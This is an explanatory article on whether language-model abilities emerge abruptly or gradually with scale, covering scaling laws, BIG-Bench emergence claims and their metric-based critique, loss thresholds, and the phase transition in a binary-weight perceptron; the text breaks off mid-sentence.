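# Model capacity and whether capability gains arrive abruptly or gradually

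## What counts as an abrupt gain

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers improve these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. As they do, the average prediction error falls along a curve so regular that developers can fit it to small models and estimate how well a large one will predict. Particular abilities improve less predictably. On some tests, all small and medium-sized models do about as well as guessing, and then scores climb steeply among larger models.

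*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the two patterns. One of its examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. The curves for average error show no such abrupt change.

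### Loss and test scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and as it processes each token it computes how heavily to draw on each earlier one. Training is a series of steps. In each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A step usually covers a large batch of text. Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four for the adjustment.

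The loss is the average penalty for these predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for a probability of one. Some papers call the loss cross-entropy, and others call it log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

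A downstream task tests one ability, such as adding numbers or answering questions about law, and its score is usually the share of answers that are right. This score can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in a million of the test text is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from a one-in-ten chance of giving the right digit to near certainty. The model has learned to add, but its overall loss has fallen by only about two millionths. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. The comparison explains how a skill can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, but not why the skill would appear suddenly.

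### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the part of it that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having only D training tokens. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

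The original constants were inaccurate, partly because the fitting program stopped too early and partly because of rounding. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and got E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2085 and b = 0.366.

With these numbers, a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens has a parameter term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.153, which together with E give a loss of 2.33. If the model is ten times larger and the data stays the same, the parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.348, or 2.23, to 0.160. The loss falls to 2.13, and perplexity falls from 10.3 to 8.4. Another tenfold increase, to 100 billion parameters, would lower the loss by only a further 0.09. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the curve has no abrupt change at any size.

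The formula's constants and form are both open to question. The standard error on B is more than 60 percent of the estimate, though the older constants would give nearly the same drop of 0.20 in this example. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that the additive form often fits worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the two penalty terms to a further power, which makes the curve more flexible without changing the best split of compute between N and D. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, warn that the exponents are not universal and that the functional form may itself be an artifact of fits with too little freedom. The rival formulas are smooth too, but any fit of a smooth curve will be smooth. The evidence for smoothness is therefore how closely the measured losses follow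 such curves, over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

### Four horizontal axes

A gain is abrupt if it happens over a short stretch of something, and researchers have used at least four different somethings.

Researchers usually plot the scores of finished models of different sizes against parameter count, or against compute as a stand-in. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that the two choices give curves of similar shape, because most model families had scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. But compute can fail as a stand-in for size, as it does with Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's group built with a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and about the same compute.

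Another axis is data, measured either by the number of tokens or by task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. Data and size are hard to separate in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended doubling the tokens with every doubling of the parameters, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice held up when the original analysis was deliberately distorted. In a family of models that follows the advice, a jump that seems to come from size could equally come from data.

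A plot against training steps follows a single model through training. The best-known abrupt gain on this axis is grokking, in which a model starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has memorized the training examples. Ganguli and colleagues distinguish grokking from jumps with model size in a footnote, but later writers have not always kept the two separate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which collects cases from the history of technology, measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance came relative to the earlier trend. An advance that makes 10 to 100 years' worth of progress on one occasion is a moderate discontinuity, and one that makes 100 or more is a large one. Discontinuity is different from speed, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out, because progress can be very fast and still pass through every intermediate stage.

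Evidence that a gain is abrupt on one axis does not by itself show that it is abrupt on another. A skill might appear within a few hundred steps in every training run, early enough that all the finished models have it and a plot against model size is flat. Or it might improve slowly during training and still be missing from every finished model below 10 billion parameters. How abrupt a gain looks over calendar time depends on which models developers choose to build. If a company trains a model with 1 billion parameters and then one with 100 billion, the public sees a sudden gain, even if the skill would have improved gradually across the sizes in between.

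### Discontinuous, steep or unforeseen

Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They applied the term to, among others, a set of tasks from the test collection BIG-Bench on which performance seemed to jump. Others use the term differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) repeats a list of definitions by Rogers and Luccioni. One is that the ability appears sharply and unpredictably, and another is that the model was not explicitly trained for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds the same split in the literature. An ability can meet one of these definitions but not another, so it helps to set the word aside and ask which claim is being made.

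The strongest claim is that the score is truly discontinuous, meaning it jumps by a fixed amount however small the step along the axis. No experiment on model size can establish this, because parameters come in whole numbers and developers train only a few sizes. Some phase transitions in physics are exactly discontinuous, but only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

Most claims that a capability jumped amount to the weaker claim that it rose steeply but continuously. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that when data are sparse, such as five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale, a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look like a break.

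The third claim, that nobody foresaw the rise, is more about the observers than the shape of the curve. Even a gradual gain can go unforeseen if nobody tests for it, and Ganguli and colleagues think whole areas of competence may stay hidden until someone happens to type the right input. Observers can also foresee a steep gain if a finer measurement changes beforehand.

Even the steepness of a gain depends on how the chart is drawn. Suppose a score equals C/(C + 10^23), where C is training compute in arithmetic operations. The table gives each point's position on a logarithmic axis from 10^20 to 10^25 and on a linear axis from zero to 10^25.

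| Compute | Score | Distance along logarithmic axis | Distance along linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 10^21 | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 10^22 | 9% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 60% | 1% |
| 10^24 | 91% | 80% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On the logarithmic axis, the curve is an ordinary S, nearly flat at first, then steep around 10^23, then flat again. On the linear axis, everything up to 10^22 fits into the first thousandth of the width, so the flat start disappears and the curve rises almost vertically at the left edge before leveling off. Magnifying the stretch below 10^23 shows this rise as a gently bending slope.

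GPT-3's addition scores behave in much the same way. They form what Ganguli and colleagues call a hockey stick when plotted against a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, they rise by roughly 1 percentage point per extra billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and by a little over 0.4 points per billion from there to 175 billion. The steepest part therefore comes early and the large jump at the end disappears, though there are too few models to tell what happens in between. The right axis depends on the question. The logarithmic axis suits questions about when gains will arrive, as long as developers multiply their compute by a steady factor each year, because equal distances then represent equal times. The linear axis suits questions about how much extra scale each further point requires.

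### Capacity and parameter count

Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, but it is an imperfect measure of capacity, which is how much the model can store or represent. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define capacity as the largest amount of information a model can hold about its training data, whatever those data are. They estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, but individual models in their table range from 2.9 to 4.2, depending on depth, width and numerical precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method and reports only about 0.8 for another transformer family. The range of 2 to 4 bits in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore does not apply to all models.

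Measured capacity also depends on training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count something narrower, the facts that a model can produce on request. They find 2 bits per parameter if each fact comes up 1,000 times in training and 1 bit if it comes up 100 times. Compressing each stored parameter to 4 bits after training lowers the 2 bits to 0.7. On those numbers, a model with 7 billion parameters might hold 14 billion bits of knowledge with 1,000 exposures per fact, 7 billion with 100, or about 5 billion with 1,000 exposures followed by compression.

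Even the parameter count is ambiguous for many recent models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8 percent of their parameters per token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) likewise concludes that knowledge depends on the stored total.

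Besides storage, capacity can mean how many pairs of variables and values a model can keep apart while reading a single text, which is the subject of *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026). In the Pythia family, that number stays between 3 and 6 while the parameter count rises 29-fold, but a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reaches the top of the scale. Wei and colleagues suggest that depth could matter similarly, since a calculation with many sequential steps may require many layers, and two models with equal parameter counts can have very different numbers of layers. If an ability requires a certain capacity, it will appear at different parameter counts in different families, and a chart that mixes families will blur a sharp threshold.

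### Possible causes and warning time

Researchers still disagree about why some gains are abrupt. The scoring rule may hide steady progress until whole answers are correct. Models below some size may lack the capacity for a skill. The training data may contain too few distinct tasks for a general method to be useful. The task may consist of parts that are useless until all of them are in place. The random starting values of the training run may also determine which models acquire the skill and when.

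The causes matter to testers and regulators because they affect warning time, the time between the first detectable sign of a dangerous ability and the point at which it can do serious harm. If harm becomes serious at a score of 50 percent on the S-shaped curve in the table, and the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, a test that can detect a score of 1 percent gives four years' warning, while one that detects nothing below 9 percent gives two. If the ability went straight from nothing to 50 percent at 10^23 operations, neither test would give any warning.

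## BIG-Bench: tasks that seemed to jump, and the case against the scoring

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, ranging from arithmetic and word puzzles to naming a film from a string of emojis. Researchers from across the field contributed the tasks and published results for several families of models in 2022. Scores improved steadily with model size on some tasks and jumped on others.

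Wei and colleagues counted these cases the same year. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, calling a task emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose substantially above it. They found 67 emergent tasks, about a third of the total. Scores improved smoothly on another 58, and no model beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions or scores did not depend on model size.

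One of the 67 tasks consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version still solved only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than 10 percent of every other kind of arithmetic problem. The 175-billion-parameter version solved every two-digit addition, but only about 25 percent of four-digit problems and 9 to 10 percent of five-digit ones.

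Similar jumps appeared outside BIG-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. Ganguli and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30 percent with fewer than 6 billion parameters and 60 percent with 280 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at full size. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. But PaLM, a later Google model family, rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

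The steepness of these rises is harder to establish than their number. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the first model to beat chance on each of the 67 tasks. For 25 of them, that model is the largest PaLM, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the next largest. With only one point above chance, a chart shows that the gain occurred somewhere between those two sizes, but not how steep it was. Factors other than parameter count also mattered. On 14 tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

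The BIG-Bench collaboration already suspected the scoring, because the loss on the correct answers often improved smoothly while the task score stayed flat. Wei and colleagues checked six emergent tasks and found the same pattern on all six. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation. Three tasks that require written answers jumped even under measures that give partial credit, and so did many multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer exactly right.

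### Requiring every token to be right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the suspicion into a general explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Counting wrong tokens gives a score of about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows:

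| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model in the first row gets half its tokens right, but its exact-match score makes it look almost incapable. By the third row the score has risen to 77 percent, although each token is at most twice as likely to be right.

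Multiple-choice scoring also distorts progress. The model gets one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. If the correct option rises from 24 to 27 percent while its closest rival falls from 28 to 26, the score for that question goes from zero to one.

A small test set can also make low accuracy look like zero. A model that answers one question in 10,000 correctly has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few very large models, so the charts have gaps where the scores rise.

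To connect the calculation to model size, they assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, k/N^a, where N is the parameter count. The chance of getting an answer of L tokens fully correct is then exp(−Lk/N^a). A longer answer has the same effect as a larger k, which is to move the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. If a were one third, a five-token answer would need 125 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same score. Scores on long answers therefore stay near zero over a wide range of sizes in which scores on short answers are already improving.

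GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this formula only if the exponent a is surprisingly large. The rise from 8 percent at 13 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion requires a to be about 0.93, while the exponent for overall loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit is only 0.35. If each answer took three tokens, the chance of getting a token right would have been less than 0.22 below 6 billion parameters, 0.43 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. The scoring exaggerates the gain, but per-token accuracy still rises fast, and p^L does not explain why.

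The assumption that p is constant also fails for longer sums. If the largest GPT-3 had a 0.93 chance of getting each digit right, it should have solved about 75 percent of four-digit problems and 69 percent of five-digit ones, far more than it did. Each digit must be harder to get right in longer sums, perhaps because there are more carries to track. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither independent errors nor a constant error rate is realistic and offer the formula as an approximation.

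### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples before each problem. Under exact scoring, accuracy on problems with longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

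They also kept the exact scoring and generated more test questions. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is strong evidence that the accuracies that had looked like zero were above zero, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest and nobody could test a model in between.

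For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, reasoning that if jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. They scored each combination of task, metric and model family for emergence by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench prefers showed possible jumps. Wei's hand-labeled list included jumps on only 4 metrics, and two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

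That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used these two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The better argument is that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and the jumps appear under some and not others. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the researchers took multiple-choice tasks with a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared again. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave to the options and the correct values, which are one for the right option and zero for the rest.

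Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why scores on the three written tasks jumped despite partial credit. One of the measures was from the ROUGE family, which compares an answer with reference texts. In their simulations, a ROUGE score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 percent, so a measure that gives partial credit can still change abruptly.

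In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. By giving credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly, they got similar results with transformers that classified several handwritten characters in a row and with a network that classified handwritten digits. These experiments prove that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that it produced the jumps reported in language models.

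The paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that only the earlier claims are in doubt. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

### Exact success and long chains of steps

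In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that users often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. A smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict a larger model's score on exact answers, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Wei also pointed out that not every task improves smoothly even under a measure such as loss, which has a large kink on a task that involves transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet.

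In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that once a jump is known, someone can usually find a transformation that makes it look smooth, but a forecaster has to choose the transformation beforehand. Another replied that partial credit is not an unusual idea, and made the testable prediction that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing smooth progress on new benchmarks. A third noted that a model able to design 90 percent of a pathogen might be harmless while one able to design all of it would not be, which is a reason to look for continuous measures that rise before the dangerous threshold.

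The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that gradual improvement can look abrupt when it is measured against a threshold. An athlete in training may jump a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply around the week when the usual jump reaches one meter. But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, need a long series of steps, and a single mistake can ruin the result. In those cases the sharp rise comes from the task itself, and a more lenient scoring rule would hide the fact that the model had failed. With 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds in 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent in 90 percent.

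In principle, a forecaster could measure a model's success rate on each step of a task and multiply the rates. Barak objects that people often do not know how to break a task into simpler steps before someone has solved it. Developers might predict the loss of their next model exactly and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

The most direct experimental challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them at regular intervals during training, and trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of the same data. On 12 benchmarks,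 models with the same loss had nearly the same score, whatever their size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues think these four benchmarks are harder. Question format is probably not the reason, because a reading test with a format close to MMLU's improved from the start.

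They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve a little before the threshold, but this can happen without any knowledge of the subject. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent halves that error to 0.75, also without using any knowledge of the questions.

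Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. Assuming that the published figures divide the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than assigning equal probability to every option. On that reading, the smooth curves show small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss fell steadily for both the correct and the wrong options. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially.

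The result has two limits. Du and colleagues tried continuous measures only on the two exams, so the thresholds for the math problems rest on exact scoring alone. Scores also climbed gradually past the threshold, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the gain was steep, only that the models did no better than guessing before the threshold under any of the three measures.

A loss threshold also explains why abilities can seem to require a certain model size. If the amount of data is fixed, loss depends only on the parameter count, so models reach the threshold at a particular size. A smaller model can reach the same threshold with more data. Developers have to observe the threshold before they can use a scaling law to predict when the next model will reach it. The figure of 2.2 does not apply to models that are trained on different text or split text into tokens differently.

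### Measuring very small success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, still counted only exact successes but gave models many more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, makes a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, enough to detect success rates of about 0.00001, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

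Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If the success rate of a model of size N is exp(−k/N^a), then the logarithm of its negative logarithm forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of N. They fitted such lines to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and extended them to predict the success rates of the largest models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 0.05987 in one series and measured 0.05990.

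That was their best result. In the other series, the prediction for HumanEval was off by about 3 percent and the one for naming films from emojis by 19 percent. The step from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters is also short. Still, Wei and colleagues had classed the emoji task as emergent because no model before the 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose above chance on it. Hu and colleagues could measure progress on it in models a thousandth of that size by giving them enough attempts.

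Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster and faster compared with the formula, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three lacked usable measurements for the smallest models, which sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as improving smoothly, but the tasks turned out to be hard to predict, unlike the emoji task, which was fairly predictable despite looking abrupt on an ordinary chart.

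Long chains of steps cannot explain the acceleration. If every step follows the formula, the easy steps soon become reliable and overall success then depends mostly on the hardest one, so growth slows relative to the straight line. This is compatible with Barak's argument, because a chain of steps still delays success and keeps it invisible for a long time, even though it doesn't make success grow faster than the formula predicts.

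Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model may contain several circuits, groups of connected components that each solve the task in a different way. A circuit that improves quickly with model size can start far behind the others and later overtake them, and overall success then rises faster. Two such circuits fit the measured curves better than one, but a formula with more adjustable numbers would be expected to fit better. The researchers call their test of the idea superficial, and for the accelerating tasks they fitted curves to existing results without predicting new ones.

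### How much the critique explains

Schaeffer and colleagues are largely right about GPT-3's arithmetic. The small models could already solve a few of the problems, and either edit distance or a larger test would have shown the progress before exact scores rose sharply. The same holds for film titles and programming, where sampling many answers reveals abilities that ordinary tests would miss. Later work has extended the method to forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which likelihood-based scores made five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable at a ten-thousandth of the target compute.

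The critique does not show that every ability is predictable. The models that Du and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on MMLU before the threshold, even under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. However, much of the evidence it cites follows single models through training, which is a different axis from the one Wei and colleagues used to plot BIG-Bench. Chance also plays a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the scores of runs that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, even under a continuous measure.

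## A perceptron with two-valued weights: the physics of a sudden transition

In some learning problems the gain is abrupt under any measure, so it can't be explained by scoring that makes gradual progress look abrupt. The best-understood example is a perceptron whose weights must each be +1 or −1. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds the products, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. As the two-valued perceptron learns from more examples, its error falls slowly at first, then drops from roughly 25 percent to zero at a particular amount of data.

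### Teacher and student

The problem has two perceptrons, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels P random inputs with +1 or −1. The student has N weights of its own and is given the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights. Suppose we pick the student's weights at random from all the settings that reproduce every label. How often will the student label a new input differently from the teacher?

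When N is large, the answer depends only on the ratio α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. Physicists call this ratio a control parameter. The order parameter, which measures how much the student has learned, is the overlap R, the share of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the share on which they differ. At R = 1 the student has found all the teacher's weights, and at R = 0 it has half of them right, as expected from guessing. At R = 0.7, it has 85 percent right.

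The overlap R determines the student's error. Each perceptron's weights define a direction in space, and the perceptron answers +1 on one side of the flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and −1 on the other. Teacher and student disagree only about inputs that fall between their two boundaries. If inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the probability of disagreement is the angle between the two weight directions divided by π. The cosine of that angle is R, so the error is arccos(R)/π, which is 50 percent at R = 0, about 25 percent at R = 0.7 and zero at R = 1.

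### Counting the students that fit

There are 2^N possible students, and each example eliminates those that get it wrong. A student with error ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and all P examples right with probability (1 − ε)^P. Multiplying this probability by the number of students at each overlap gives the expected number that remain there.

That number grows exponentially with N. Its logarithm per weight is the binary entropy s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = (1 + R)/2 is the share of correct weights. The logarithm of the expected number of remaining students, again per weight, is therefore

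s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

The first term favors bad students, because there are far more ways to get half the weights right than nearly all of them. The second term favors good students and becomes more important as α grows. If the sum is positive at a given overlap, the expected number of students with that overlap grows exponentially with N, and if it is negative, the number shrinks toward zero.

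| Overlap R | Error | s(R) | Sum at α = 1 | Sum at α = 1.448 | Sum at α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.000 | −0.311 | −0.416 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.562 | 0.157 | −0.025 | −0.086 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.423 | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.044 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.199 | 0.044 | −0.026 | −0.049 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.031 | −0.015 | −0.035 | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, about e^157 students with an overlap of 0.5 should still fit every label. With 1,600 examples, the expected number is e^−42 or less at every overlap below 1 in the table. The transition comes at α = 1.448, where the sum is zero at an overlap of about 0.70 and negative everywhere else below 1. The most common error among the students that still fit every label is 41 percent at α = 0.5, 33 percent at α = 1 and 25 percent just before the threshold, after which only the teacher's own weights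 are left.

The error jumps instead of falling gradually because no students close to the teacher still fit all the examples. A student with N = 10,000 weights, all but one of them correct, has an error of 2/(π√N), or 0.64 percent. At α = 1.3 there are 13,000 examples, so this student should get about 83 of them wrong, and its chance of getting none wrong is about e^−83. Only 10,000 students are this close to the teacher, so almost certainly none of them fits. The row for R = 0.99 shows the same effect, with a negative sum even at α = 1.

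*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1994) turned this count into a proof. If the expected number of wrong students that fit all the examples goes to zero, so does the chance that any exist, and any method that fits all the examples must then have found the teacher. General-purpose bounds from learning theory miss the transition because they fall smoothly in proportion to N/P. They guarantee perfect learning only after about N^1.5 examples, which is a million for 10,000 weights, while by the count about 14,500 are enough.

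### The exact threshold

The count gives only an upper limit on the threshold, because it averages over all sets of examples and a few unusual sets can dominate the average. If 999 sets out of 1,000 leave no wrong student and the last leaves a million, the average is 1,000, although a typical set leaves none. Physicists call the shortcut of averaging the count directly the annealed approximation. A harder technique, the replica method, averages the logarithm of the number of students instead, and so describes the typical case.

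The replica method gives a threshold of about 1.245. Géza Györgyi published the transition in 1990, and so did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. According to the summary in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many weight settings fit the examples below the threshold, and above it the teacher is typically the only one. A simpler argument also makes the value plausible: the threshold cannot be below 1, because N two-valued weights contain N bits of information and each label supplies at most one. Haussler and colleagues also note that the theory agrees with computer searches through every possible student for up to 32 weights.

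The replica method lacked a mathematical justification for decades. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved its formula correct for a broad class of problems, including this one. They give the threshold as about 1.249.

### First-order transitions and finite size

This is a first-order transition, meaning that the order parameter jumps. The jump occurs where one state replaces another as the dominant one, as when water freezes into ice. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) describes the two states as a solution with poor generalization, which dominates below 1.245, and one with perfect generalization, which dominates above it. In a continuous transition, there is no separate competing state. The order parameter starts to rise from zero at the threshold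 without a jump, though its curve has a kink there.

Small changes to a problem can turn a continuous transition into a first-order one, or the reverse. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022), in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, give the example of finding hidden communities in a random network from its links alone. The transition is continuous with two equal groups and first-order with more than four.

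Either kind of transition is perfectly sharp only when N is infinite. For a finite perceptron, the average number of remaining students is a sum of finitely many smooth terms, so it is smooth too. Near the threshold, most of the wrong students have an error of about 25 percent, and each new example eliminates about a quarter of them. About 24 more examples reduce their average number by a factor of 1,000, whatever N is. Those 24 examples are a sixth of the annealed threshold for 100 weights (145 examples), but less than 0.2 percent of the threshold for 10,000 weights (14,480 examples). *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) describes a similar narrowing when the labels are random and there is no teacher. The chance that at least one weight setting fits goes from nearly one to nearly zero over a range of α that shrinks as N grows.

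Language models have billions of parameters, so if one went through a transition of this kind, its finite size would hardly make the change more gradual unless the skill depended on a small part of the network.

### Getting stuck past the threshold

So far the student has been picked at random from all the settings that fit, but no practical method can make such a pick for large N. A real learner has to search, and it can remain in the poor state after the perfect state has become the better of the two. Physicists call such a state metastable, and very pure water that stays liquid below its freezing point is another example.

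The mechanism is easiest to follow for a noisy learner. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, analyze training with a random component whose strength depends on a temperature T. When the noise is strong and there are correspondingly many examples, the calculation becomes simple. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review of the physics, gives the free energy per weight as

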